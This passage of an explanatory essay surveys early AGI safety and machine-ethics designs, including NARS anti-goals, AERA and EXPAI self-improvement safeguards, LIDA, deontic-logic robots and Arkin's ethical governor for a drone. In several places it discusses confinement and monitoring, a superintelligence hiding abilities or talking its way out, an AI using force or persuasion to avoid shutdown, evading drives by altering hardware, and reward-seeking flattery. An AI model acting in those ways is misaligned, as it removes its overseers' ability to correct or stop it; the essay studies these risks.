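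The derived goal has the same form as the original, so the robot can use it to derive further goals, such as buying paint, without considering the plants again. Wang thought the goals a system derived this way could eventually dominate the ones its designers gave it.

### Causing harm in order to avoid it

Xu found a different fault, in how NARS represents avoidance. Programmers often wrote "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". In Xu's example, a system has learned that pressing a button is followed by no hurt with a frequency of 0.9. It has also learned that pressing the button when a light is on leads to hurt with a frequency of 0.7. Both beliefs and the goal have a confidence of 0.99.

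The system derives the goal "press the button" from the ordinary rule, with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.88. The case against pressing when the light is on has a frequency of only 0.7, so the system may press the button to avoid being hurt and get hurt as a result, though it had no need to press at all. More practice with the light off would make this worse, because every harmless press is further evidence that pressing leads to "not hurt".

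Xu's solution was to add a separate kind of statement, the anti-goal, for events the system should avoid. If getting hurt is an anti-goal and pressing leads to getting hurt, pressing becomes an anti-goal too. Before the system acts to prevent an event, it needs evidence that its action makes a difference. For example, it has evidence that a fan prevents overheating if a machine stays cool with the fan on and overheats with it off.

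Xu tested this on a minimal system in four situations. For 80 cycles the system pressed the button at random and learned what happened, and for another 80 it acted on the goals it had derived. It pressed the button to get food or prevent hurt, and left it alone when pressing would cause hurt or prevent food. The test shows that someone can find and repair a safety fault in a design without a finished AGI, but it covered only a few rules and a tiny vocabulary, so it does not show that a larger system would be safe. Xu credits Wang's guidance for the solution, though the solution does not fit easily with Wang's view that safety depends mainly on education.

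Other recent work could make such faults easier to find. *DriftScript* (2026) offers a language for programming NARS agents, because the standard notation is hard to read and slows debugging. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a set of reasoning problems translated into NARS programs. The set includes only programs that gave the known answer when run. Someone could build a similar set of problems about avoiding harm.

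### Wang's case for education

Wang set out his position in April 2012 in a two-week exchange with Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, published as *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up work on safety and slow down work on making AI more capable, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Wang thought this was wrong.

Wang argued that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience. Designers can choose its initial goals, but they cannot control everything that happens to it, so they cannot determine which goals it will pursue later. Fixing its goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee safety, but it would produce an ordinary, unintelligent computer. Even an AI with the right goals could do damage through ignorance when it met something new. He also asked where the specification of the right goals would come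 from, since people rarely agree on anything.

He concluded that a friendly AI would mainly be the result of "proper education, not proper design". He thought designing a safe AI was as impossible as requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. Teachers would need to know how the system learned, so a theory of education had to wait for a working system. Researchers would develop most of that theory by interacting with "baby AGIs".

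Two of these objections concern whether builders could act on the advice: nobody could supply the specification, and it was too early to write the lessons. The others would have applied even if the Singularity Institute had produced a detailed plan. Wang thought that the institute had the wrong idea of AGI and that a guarantee was impossible. He also said that AGI researchers had ignored Friendly AI because they could not be bothered to criticize it, not because they found it indisputable.

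### Final goals and early research

Muehlhauser replied that his own definition of intelligence, the efficient use of resources to achieve goals, was broader than Wang's and covered systems like NARS. He agreed that an AGI would change its instrumental goals, which it holds only as means to other goals. But he expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. He took this argument from Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to finish *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, people can be fairly confident that it will do so, even if they cannot predict each move.

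The example of the painted tomatoes fits Muehlhauser's account, since only the robot's means changed. Wang needed the stronger claim that a system's original goals can also lose their influence. This is plausible for a program that never has time to trace each goal back to its source, but he gave no example of it in the dialogue. Muehlhauser's argument depends on the AI being able to recognise its final goals and foresee a threat to them. NARS might gain these abilities as it grew more capable, or its designers might have to build them in. Wang did not respond to the argument and ended the exchange the next day, saying that both sides had made their beliefs clear.

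Muehlhauser also denied that safety research had to wait for AGI. He had published a list of open problems and thought that most of them could be studied without knowing how to build AGI. For example, philosophers and AI researchers could already study what humans want and how a machine might learn it. Wang was probably right that a teacher needs to know how the pupil learns, but deciding what to teach does not require that knowledge.

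When Wang wrote that greater safety required more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether this also applied to research on making bird flu more deadly to humans. Wang answered that nobody had the evidence or arguments to justify asking other AGI researchers to slow down. Goertzel wanted to place much the same burden of proof on the institute.

### When education fails

One reader of the dialogue accepted Wang's comparison with children and found it alarming. The reader wrote that people are "terrible at educating children", who often grow up to be awful, and that an AI would also lack the drives and physical limits that make most people fairly predictable. The reader added that even if Wang had shown safe design to be impossible, this would not justify continuing to build AGI.

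Another reader answered that most children grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan. Somebody then asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. Another reply pointed out that developers can control an AI's upbringing far more closely than any parent could. They could presumably also save a copy of the AI before each lesson and restore it if the lesson went badly, though this would work only if they could tell that something had gone wrong.

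Wang conceded that controlling a system's experience would not guarantee its safety. His advice to "educate it properly" also had a fault that builders often found in outsiders' advice, since it did not specify what a programmer should build or how a teacher should test the system. Thórisson's group tried to address both problems.

### AERA and its seed

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes how an AERA system grows from its seed. The system stores what it learns as small models, each linking two patterns. If a model links an open valve to wet soil, AERA can run it forwards to predict wet soil, or backwards to derive the goal of opening the valve. It adds models when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, and discards those that perform badly.

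A model's reliability is the number of its correct predictions divided by one more than the total number of its predictions. This equals frequency times confidence in NARS if k is 1. A model that has been right 19 times out of 20 has a reliability of 19/21, or about 0.90.

The programmers write top-level goals or constraints, called drives, into the seed. AERA cannot directly observe whether it has satisfied a drive such as "keep operating successfully", so the programmers also write a model that links the drive to something it can observe, such as a reward from the system's owner. Relying on such a signal has the same weakness as relying on the teacher's approval in OpenCog.

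Nivel and colleagues set limits on this growth. The most important one for safety is that AERA must not rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations, since it might then escape its designers' constraints. This is a proper engineering requirement because it applies to a specific component, and a tester can check whether the running system can change that component.

Like Hibbard's agent that never changes its utility function, such a system will keep even a mistaken drive, so someone outside must be able to correct it. Yet under the same list of requirements, AERA had to operate for long periods without its designers' intervention once it left the laboratory. The 2013 design also let operators give only indirect instructions, which AERA would evaluate based on what it knew.

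### Raising a baby AGI

Thórisson and Wang wrote the four-page paper *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) with Jordi Bieger, a researcher at Reykjavik University. They argue that nobody can predict the long-term behaviour of a fallible, adaptive system in a complex environment, even with its full source code. But its designers can rely on it starting with no experience and only the knowledge and computing power they give it.

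Safety writers had already suggested confining an AGI, keeping it in a virtual world, monitoring it and resetting it. The usual objection is that a superintelligence would talk its way out or hide its abilities. Bieger and colleagues answered that a baby AGI could do neither. Its keepers should easily notice if it started to improve itself radically, acquire computers or learn about warfare. They should let it develop "as far as we are comfortable with" and use what they observed to make it safer.

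In the meantime they would teach it peaceful ways to achieve its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. The paper suggests that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it does not have and has never practised. Knowing that it could fail, or that more powerful AIs might exist, might also deter an AI that wanted to destroy humanity.

This is a sensible way to begin, and it answers the complaint that safety work must wait for a finished AGI. It is much less convincing about when to stop. Bieger and colleagues give no measure of radical self-improvement, and keepers may differ widely in what they are comfortable with. Yudkowsky's improvements counter had faults, but it set a number at which the system would shut down. The argument is also in tension with itself, because if nobody can predict how an adaptive system will develop, its good behaviour at one stage is weak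 evidence about the next. Bieger and colleagues did not think the danger could appear in a single step, but they offered no test to confirm that the next step would be small.

### Self-modification on probation

A year later, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) described a more detailed approach called experience-based AI, or EXPAI, with AERA as its proof of concept. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier designed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The new paper rejected proof as the sole basis for trusting a self-improving system, but allowed that engineers might prove some properties of its parts.

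Like Goertzel, they doubted that a proof's assumptions would hold in the real world. They added that finding a provably good change could take far too much computing power. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, also makes it difficult for a system that relies on proofs to verify its successors, though researchers were looking for ways around this. A system might also prove that every change served its goal even though the goal was wrong.

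An EXPAI system makes many tiny changes and tests them through experience. New knowledge starts with very low confidence. At first, the system can use it only to make predictions, not to choose actions, and deletes it if the predictions fail. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, later said in a talk that changes should also be reversible. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) called the method a "backward-looking 'proof'" of self-improvement.

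Judging knowledge by its record of success screens out useless knowledge well but gives poor protection against rare disasters. Suppose the greenhouse robot learns a model that predicts a new fertiliser will not harm the plants. If the model has been right 990 times out of 1,000, AERA's formula gives it a reliability of 990/1001, or about 0.99. The robot would surely be allowed to act on the model, even though one of the ten failures might have poisoned the whole crop.

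EXPAI has other safeguards for this. Before the system commits to a subgoal, it must simulate the effects and check them against its requirements and existing commitments. It also has a drive to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, so that it cannot choose to ignore evidence that it has broken a constraint. The people responsible for the system can change its requirements while it is running, a form of outside correction that the 2013 requirements lacked. The system cannot change the routines that generate its subgoals.

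Steunebrink and colleagues define a constraint as a goal that targets the negative of a state, which resembles the notation that Xu later found ambiguous in NARS. Simulation might catch mistakes caused by this ambiguity, such as pressing the button when the light is on, if the system predicts well enough. Steunebrink and colleagues also acknowledge that careful programming cannot stop a system from getting around its drives by altering its own hardware.

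### Tests under pressure

The remaining safeguard was a "Test Theory" for deciding how far to trust a growing system. Each test would have a task with its own requirements, a system to attempt it, and a person to judge the result. That person might then release the system, send it back for more lessons, correct the requirements or scrap the design.

Testers would look for understanding as well as correct answers. A system with little understanding might only say whether a picture of an upside-down table shows a table. A system with more understanding would explain that somebody needs to turn the table over before it can hold things up, and one with still more might climb on a table to reach a high shelf without having been taught to.

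Testers would also apply pressure by giving the system tasks that it could complete only by coming close to breaking a constraint. They would start with tasks where failure would do little harm. In the greenhouse, they might ask the robot to finish watering before noon while a child stood in its path. They could then shorten the deadline and record whether it slowed down, warned them that it would be late or drove too close to the child. This is much closer to an engineering requirement than Wang's advice about education, although the paper gives no pass marks and reports no experiments.

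The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, helped pay for this work. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $196,650. In *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016), Steunebrink said his group was still working out what to teach, in what order, and how to test it. The approach made teachers more responsible than programmers for the outcome, and required a lot of in-person work with the machine.

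At a conference in January 2017, Steunebrink criticised a draft principle requiring any self-modifying AI to retain "verifiable safety of the full new system". He called its approach to self-improvement "wrong and unsafe", and wanted people to focus on how an AI comes to understand that a chain of actions would violate an ethical constraint. The teaching had to be complete before a "deadline of control", the point at which the AI could use force or persuasion to stop somebody from switching it off. Someone must recognise that the deadline is near, as with Yudkowsky's "one step in advance".

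### What AERA demonstrated

Nivel and colleagues tested an AERA system called S1 on conversation. It watched two of its developers, who appeared as characters in a virtual room, and then took the place of either one. It needed about two and a half minutes of observation for a simple task about moving blocks, and about 20 hours and some 8,000 turns for a harder one, an interview about recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words. Nivel and colleagues found no errors when S1 later performed either task.

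One of S1's top-level goals was to please the interviewer. The programmers counted this as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question. This worked well for a short interview, but a system that maximised thanks in a less controlled setting might learn to flatter people or refuse to let them leave.

The closest S1 came to a pressure test involved a time limit. S1 had seen an interviewer interrupt when time was running out. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately gave longer answers than S1 had ever encountered. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, so it interrupted. EXPAI would later require systems to anticipate threats to a constraint and act to protect it, as S1 did here, but the stakes in this test were low, since the only risk was that the interview would run over time.

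| Safety property | Status in the design | Evidence from S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot rewrite the management of its motivations | Requirement on the architecture | The conversations did not test it |
| Discards knowledge that predicts badly | Part of how AERA learns | Learned two conversation tasks without later errors |
| Predicts a broken constraint before it happens | Requirement for EXPAI | Interrupted to keep to a time limit |
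| Accepts new requirements while running | Requirement for EXPAI | The conversations did not test it |
| Understands and respects ethical constraints | Aim of the teaching and Test Theory | None |

The properties that became design requirements mostly concern how AERA changes itself, and an engineer can specify them without deciding what is ethical. The group left ethics to the teachers and did not yet have a curriculum in 2016.

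### A rule for the institute

*Safe Baby AGI* explicitly set aside the danger that people would misuse AI. Thórisson addressed this danger as managing director of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a non-profit that connects academic research with industry. On 31 August 2015, IIIM (2015) announced an ethics policy that ruled out work intended for military operations. The policy took several years to prepare and had the support of every employee and board member. Thórisson thought the policy suited a country with no standing army.

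The policy forbids projects intended to injure people, cause them severe emotional distress, invade their privacy, violate their human rights, break the law, or prepare for violence or war. The institute also refuses military funding. The 2015 announcement ruled out working with any organisation that had received any military funding in the previous five years.

The April 2025 version of IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy* is more lenient towards some partners. It still rules out organisations that the military controls, and those whose existence or operation the military explicitly funds, even in part. Its "5-15 rule" allows collaboration with civilian institutions that have done some military-funded work, unless such work made up 15% or more of their projects over the past five years. The new introduction mentions ChatGPT and humanoid robots, but the rules still concern the institute's conduct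 rather than the design of its AI.

Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) described IIIM as the first research centre in the world to adopt such a policy. This may be true of AI laboratories, but the idea was not new. IIIM praised Japanese universities for avoiding military research since the Second World War. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) reports that many German universities and institutes have adopted "civil clauses", voluntary commitments to work only for peaceful purposes, and that the European Commission and some governments have recently questioned the clauses' usefulness. Thórisson told Iceland Review (2015) that people who had already thought about the issue were overwhelmingly positive, but that the rest of the research community had said little in the first few weeks.

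The funding rule passes all five tests of an engineering requirement, even though no engineer has to build anything. It applies to the institute's decisions about money and partners. Staff can find out who paid for a project, compare the share with the 15% threshold, and turn the partner down if necessary. They could start at once, without knowing how general intelligence works. IIIM also had existing policies to imitate and needed the agreement only of its own staff and board, and the main cost was the money it refused.

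The clause about severe emotional distress is much vaguer, but people can still use it. If a company asked IIIM for software to intimidate prisoners, the board would understand the problem. In a borderline case, it could discuss the request or ask the company for more information. To give AERA the same rule, a programmer would have to describe distress in terms the system can measure, as the developers did when they reduced pleasing an interviewer to hearing "thank you". The system would then have to apply that description in situations the programmer had not imagined, and keep applying it as it learned.

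IIIM's policy covers less than such a rule would. It cannot prevent a peaceful project from going wrong by accident, or stop an army from using IIIM's published civilian research. The board can also change the policy, as it did in 2025. This is convenient for an organisation, but AERA's designers had to decide who could change the system's requirements and make sure that the system itself could not.

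## LIDA, deontic logic and the ethical governor: machine ethics written into systems

Thórisson's institute could adopt ethical rules for its staff years before anyone knew how to write such rules for AERA. Three other groups tried to put ethics into the software itself. Stan Franklin helped work out how LIDA could make moral decisions. Selmer Bringsjord's group wanted robots to act only after a program had proved the action permissible. Ronald Arkin's group built a component to stop a simulated military drone from firing unlawfully. The drone was not a general AI, but it is a useful comparison because Arkin's group got further than the other two.

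### A moral decision in LIDA

Franklin wrote *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) with Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on machine morality. They noted that AGI and machine ethics had hardly overlapped except in discussions of Friendly AI. They argued that many moral decisions use the same mechanisms as any other decision, so a builder could start without a separate moral module.

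LIDA follows Global Workspace Theory, the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes work at once and compete for attention, and the winner's content goes out to all the others. Wallach and colleagues illustrated this with an employee who feels an urge to copy the company's Photoshop software onto a home computer. A LIDA agent would go through the following cycle in about 300 milliseconds.

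1. **Perception.** Detectors activate nodes in the agent's perceptual memory, including nodes for feelings. Each feeling is always positive or always negative, and its activation measures its strength.
2. **Understanding.** The most active nodes enter a workspace, where they call up memories of similar events.
3. **Attention.** Small programs called attention codelets gather parts of the workspace into coalitions. These compete, and strong feelings help a coalition to win.
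4. **Action.** The agent broadcasts the winning content, which activates suitable templates for action. Feelings make some templates more likely to win, and the agent selects one.

Most moral behaviour would take a single cycle of this kind, without any reasoning about rules. An unfamiliar situation would start a deliberation lasting many cycles, modelled on William James's account of the will. For example, one codelet proposes copying Photoshop, which starts a timer. The agent already associates copying with stealing, so the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from memory. A second codelet uses the rule to object, which stops the timer. A third may restart it by supporting the proposal on the grounds that the copy would be used for work. If the timer runs out with no further objection, the agent copies the software.

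Each restart gives the timer less time, and each codelet weakens whenever it gets attention, which stops the argument from going on for ever. Suppose the proposal starts at strength 9 and the objection at 6, each loses 1 whenever it gets attention, and neither can get attention below 3. The objection can interrupt four times, at strengths 6, 5, 4 and 3. The proposal then returns at strength 5, meets no objection and goes through. If the objection started at 10, it would outlast the proposal, and the agent would have to think of something else, such as buying a second licence.

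A rule in LIDA therefore influences the agent's decision but does not strictly constrain it. An approaching deadline can also force a decision before the agent has answered every objection. This is realistic as a model of people, but it would not satisfy an engineer who needed to guarantee that a robot never steals. Wallach and colleagues, who offered no such guarantee, wanted an agent to consider as much ethically relevant information as it could in the time available, and accepted that it might fall short of ethical ideals.

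With repetition, a rule can move from deliberation into perception. If the agent often rejects unlicensed copying, it may form a node for "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", linked to unpleasant feelings. The node then keeps the idea of copying the software from being proposed. After any action, another codelet compares the result with what the agent expected, and the difference makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the action.

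Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was only a design. Franklin's group had implemented only parts of LIDA, although it had a working predecessor, IDA, which found new postings for US Navy sailors. LIDA had no model of other people's beliefs and intentions, and no codelets for noticing morally relevant facts, such as distress in someone's face or voice. Wallach and colleagues called LIDA "morally neutral" because an agent built on it might follow a strong impulse without considering anyone else.

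The group had also not yet designed a way for LIDA to learn what deserves attention. An agent that doesn't notice a frightened patient cannot weigh the patient's interests, however good its rules are. Similar gaps remain in newer systems. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compares LIDA's competition and broadcast with a recent design called Global Workspace Agents and finds that the newer design does not learn from outcomes which kinds of content to admit.

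### CareBot and the diabetic patient

Tamas Madl and Franklin addressed a much narrower problem in a chapter of *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (Trappl, 2015). Their CareBot was a LIDA agent in a simple two-dimensional simulation with patients, a kitchen, a medicine cabinet and a power socket. It could fetch food, drinks and medicine, and alert a caregiver if a patient showed no vital signs.

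In one example, CareBot is next to a patient who is waiting for food when another patient calls out. Two coalitions compete, one for delivering the food and one for answering the call. The delivery would probably win, unless a detector recognised the call as a medical emergency and gave it much more activation.

Madl and Franklin then supposed that the waiting patient is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert. They proposed a detector for sugary food that would activate a "concern" node, leading CareBot to contact a caregiver instead of handing over the dessert. If no caregiver could be reached, CareBot would have to weigh the patient's right to choose against the danger to the patient's health. LIDA could not yet do this weighing, which is the part of the example that most resembles a moral dilemma.

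| Part of the design | Status in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Choosing an action in a single cycle | Working in LIDA agents |
| Limits on speed and on what CareBot may carry | Included in the simulation |
| Sugar detector and "concern" node | Proposed |
| Moral rules stored in memory | Designed, not implemented |
| Deliberation between proposals and objections | Implemented in IDA but not in LIDA |
| Imagining the results of each option | Not developed enough to use |
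| Reflecting on the rules themselves | Beyond the software framework |

The most practical idea in the chapter was to write moral tests before writing the robot's functions, as programmers already did with tests for ordinary software. If a patient falls, for example, the acceptable results could include calling for help and checking for injuries. When the programmers later add a rule that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low, they run every old test again. If the robot now goes to its charger while a patient lies on the floor, the test fails and the programmers can see that the new rule conflicts with helping the patient. Madl and Franklin suggested taking test cases from the law and from UNESCO's casebooks on bioethics.

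These tests meet the standard for an engineering requirement because each describes a situation and the results that count as passing. They also let a team start work without agreeing on a theory of ethics. However, the chapter reports no results from such tests, and they cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Madl and Franklin also wanted to run the tests while the robot was working and switch it off if it failed one, but that could hurt a patient who was leaning on it.

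### Permission by proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello had already argued that tests were not enough, because a program can pass every test it is given and still fail later. They wanted a proof that a robot would behave well, and *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006) describes how to get one.

Their method uses deontic logic, a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. People first choose an ethical code, C, and translate it into formulas. They add general truths about such things as time and action, Ω, and facts about the robot's surroundings, D, such as the floor plan of a hospital. Before the robot performs a meaningful action a, a theorem prover must establish that the action is allowed:

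D, C, Ω ⊢ a is permissible

This resembles Jackson's formula for the lift. The robot must also perform every action that the code makes obligatory, as far as conflicts between actions allow. If the prover cannot settle a case, the robot stops while people investigate using reasoning software.

Bringsjord and colleagues gave an example set in an intensive care unit in 2020, then 14 years away. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could end the first patient's life support to provide organs for five other people, and R2 could delay the drug to save money. Four codes are available:

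| Code | What it requires | Does it guarantee the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | No, because it places no duty on R1 |
| O* | R2 does not delay the drug and R1 does not end life support | Yes |

The best outcome is that the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug on time. To prove that O* guarantees this, the prover derives both robots' duties from the code. From these duties and the assumption that the robots fulfil all duties of a certain strict kind, it deduces that R1 will maintain life support and R2 will not delay the drug. A final formula links these two actions to the best outcome.

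The logic contributes little to the moral judgment here, because people wrote the duties into each code and ranked the outcomes, so a reader can see at once which code to choose. But code O shows why a prover could be useful. It contains nothing cruel, yet it fails because somebody left out a rule about life support. A person could easily miss such an omission in a code with thousands of rules.

The example also checks whole codes in advance rather than showing a robot seeking permission for each action. Bringsjord and colleagues had implemented the reasoning and explained how readers could check it with an ordinary theorem prover, but they reported no trial with a robot.

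### When somebody breaks a rule

Bringsjord and colleagues admitted three problems with their method. The most interesting one arises when somebody has already done wrong. They took it from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm and moved it to a hospital. Let s mean that Jones performs life-saving surgery, and t that Jones tells the patient it will happen. The symbol ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then":

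1. ought(s): Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ought(s → t): it ought to be that if Jones performs it, Jones tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ought(¬t): if Jones does not perform it, Jones ought not to tell the patient.
4. ¬s: Jones does not perform it.

All four statements could easily be true together. But in standard deontic logic, statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while 3 and 4 imply that Jones ought not to. The logic does not allow both, so the result is a contradiction.

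In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Given one, a prover using this logic could prove that any action was permissible, including ending a patient's life support, so one surgeon's failure could disable the whole safeguard. Some deontic logics avoid Chisholm's problem, and in 2006 Bringsjord's group was trying to adapt and automate them.

The second problem was speed, because searching for proofs usually takes longer in a more expressive logic. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a robot's ethical code and background knowledge to need no more than about four million formulas, which they thought existing provers could handle quickly enough. The third problem was that the method cannot work unless people can write an ethical code.

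A written rule can also leave a great deal undone. Asimov's first law forbids robots to harm people, and Bringsjord and colleagues sketched a formula for it in a single line:

Robot(x) ∧ Human(y) → (Injurious(p, y) → x ought to see to it that ¬p)

In words, if p would injure a human, every robot ought to prevent p. A prover can apply this formula easily once it has a list of events that would injure a human. Another part of the robot has to work out that a wet floor or a sharp remark belongs on the list.

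### A governor for lethal force

With US Army funding, Arkin's group at Georgia Tech built its ethical governor for a robot that already had a controller. The name comes from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the controller and the weapons and checks every proposal to use lethal force. The group took the governor's rules from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may or must fire on a particular mission.

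Each rule is a record of its type (prohibition or obligation), its source, whether it is active, and when it applies. For example, one prohibition applies when the system has identified a target near a cultural landmark. The design stores the laws of war separately from the mission's rules, and requires two-key permission to change them. Arkin's group cited Bringsjord's method as a possible source for the logic, but the prototype used simpler propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with words such as "and" and "or".

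When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works as follows:

1. It checks that the system has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks every active prohibition, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It looks for at least one obligation to attack such a target, and blocks the attack if there is none.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that break no prohibition and keep the expected damage within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.
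5. If it blocks the attack, it tells the planning system which rule was responsible, and the drone continues its mission.

The group demonstrated this with a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a zone where the drone was allowed to attack, but the governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack.

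In the other test, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both but might have killed the people in the taxi. The limit for this target allowed some civilian casualties, so the governor approved the attack.

The order of the search affects this result, so choosing it is a moral decision, though it looks like a technical detail. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and accepts the first one that keeps the damage within the limit. In the demonstration, which used hypothetical figures, that was a bomb that had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A missile on the same drone endangered civilians within only 20 feet but had a 20% chance of success. The governor never compared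 the two, because it had already found an acceptable way to use the bomb. If a programmer had reversed the order, the governor might have spared the people in the taxi and let the convoy escape.

Even so, the governor is a good example of ethical guidance that became an engineering requirement. The requirement covers one component and one kind of action. The rules state what the component must look for and when it must block an attack, and a tester can put a simulated hospital next to a target to see how the governor responds.

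The ethical governor could also block an attack, a simple response that usually avoids immediate harm. A care robot has no equivalent response, because a patient who has fallen may die if the robot does nothing. Neither the governor nor Bringsjord's hospital robots were supposed to rewrite themselves, so their designers could leave aside Friendly AI's demand that goals remain stable through self-improvement.

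### Seeing, weighing and choosing

Arkin's group described accurate identification of targets as a major assumption. Suppose a drone observes 1,000 groups of people, of which 20 are enemy soldiers. Its software recognises 95% of the soldiers and mistakes 2% of the other groups for soldiers. It will correctly label 19 groups as soldiers and mislabel about 20 others, so about half of the groups it labels as soldiers will be civilians. The governor could apply every rule perfectly and still approve attacks on some of those civilians.

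The design includes a certainty threshold, and the group suggested that a drone whose certainty falls below it could look for more evidence. This helps only if the drone estimates its certainty accurately. Arkin expected that robots would eventually identify targets better than soldiers in the confusion of battle, and hoped that this would reduce civilian deaths. That is possible, but the simulation could not test it.

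Rules can also conflict, and each group handled this differently. LIDA lets the stronger side win. The governor puts prohibitions above obligations and uses a table to set how much damage a target justifies. Bringsjord's method stops and refers the question to people when its prover cannot decide, which is sensible if they can answer in time. According to work from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University, people deal with inconsistent duties by looking for reasons to keep some and drop others, and later use the same reasons to defend what they did.

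Several projects have tried to make formal rules more flexible. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses defeasible norms, which give way to exceptions, for agents that learn from reward. For example, a care robot might follow a rule against entering bedrooms at night unless somebody calls for help. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) applies legal reasoning to robots' plans, and draws on Arkin's governor and on logics for duties that arise after somebody has broken a rule. Standard deontic logic could not handle duties of this kind in Chisholm's example.

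Other work replaces some yes-or-no verdicts with numbers. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) turns each rule into a degree of compliance that a robot's controller can use continuously. If the greenhouse robot is supposed to stay a metre from people, it could slow down gradually as it approached that distance, instead of treating 1.01 metres as full compliance and 0.99 as a violation. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) similarly combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check against explicit rules, for robot arms.

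*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) keeps both kinds of guidance. Its rules are hard constraints that define which actions are acceptable, while its values measure how strongly each action promotes or damages something people care about. It only sketches the mathematics and deliberately leaves open which ethical theory to use. For CareBot, a designer would still have to decide whether respecting the patient's choice of dessert was a constraint or a value, and how much weight to give it relative to the patient's health.

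Arkin's group had avoided much of this work by relying on the laws of war. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) argued that robots in other settings, such as eldercare and childcare, also needed to follow moral standards. These settings have no code as detailed as the laws of war. In a later project, Arkin's laboratory and researchers at Penn State considered whether a robot should deliberately lose a game to a child, or deceive an older person to make learning to sort pills less frustrating. They planned to record what people would do in these situations as a baseline. These data could inform a requirement, though people's usual behaviour is not always right.

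Bringsjord and colleagues left the choice of ethical code to the people in charge, and said their method could combine ethical theories, using one for doses of painkillers and another for mercy killing. Paul Bello, one of those colleagues, later oversaw a US Navy research programme on moral robots, which RPI's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* describes. Scheutz, who led the project, defined moral competence partly as the ability to reason with laws and conventions "on which humans tend to agree". That definition makes the engineering easier but leaves out the disputes in which the choice of code matters most.

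For cases in which no code could be written, Bringsjord and his colleagues strongly recommended that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists could state the governing principles in clear English. A hospital can follow this rule by refusing to buy robots that do not meet it, although a programmer cannot put the rule into the robot itself.

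## Shane Legg and DeepMind: from doubting proof to testing learning agents

Bringsjord's group wanted people to state a robot's ethical principles before anyone built it. Shane Legg started instead from a definition of intelligence. It included no ethics, but it described an agent precisely enough for later researchers to work out what the agent would do. Before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Legg worked as a software developer and earned a doctorate at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Steunebrink also worked, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*.

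### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, is a theoretical agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in any environment that a computer could simulate. At each step it performs an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses its next action as follows:

1. It finds every program that would have produced its observations so far, given the actions it took. Each of these programs is a possible explanation of the world.
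2. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much.
3. For each available action, it works out the future reward that each program predicts and takes the weighted average.
4. It performs the action with the highest average.

Suppose only two programs fit what the greenhouse robot has seen. In the first, which is 10 bits long, watering always revives a wilted plant. In the second, which is 12 bits long, watering never works on Sundays. The first gets four times the weight of the second, so on a Sunday the robot gives watering an 80% chance of working. Real explanations would be far longer, and no computer can run AIXI because it would have to consider infinitely many of them, including programs that never finish.

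In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define how intelligent any other agent is:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

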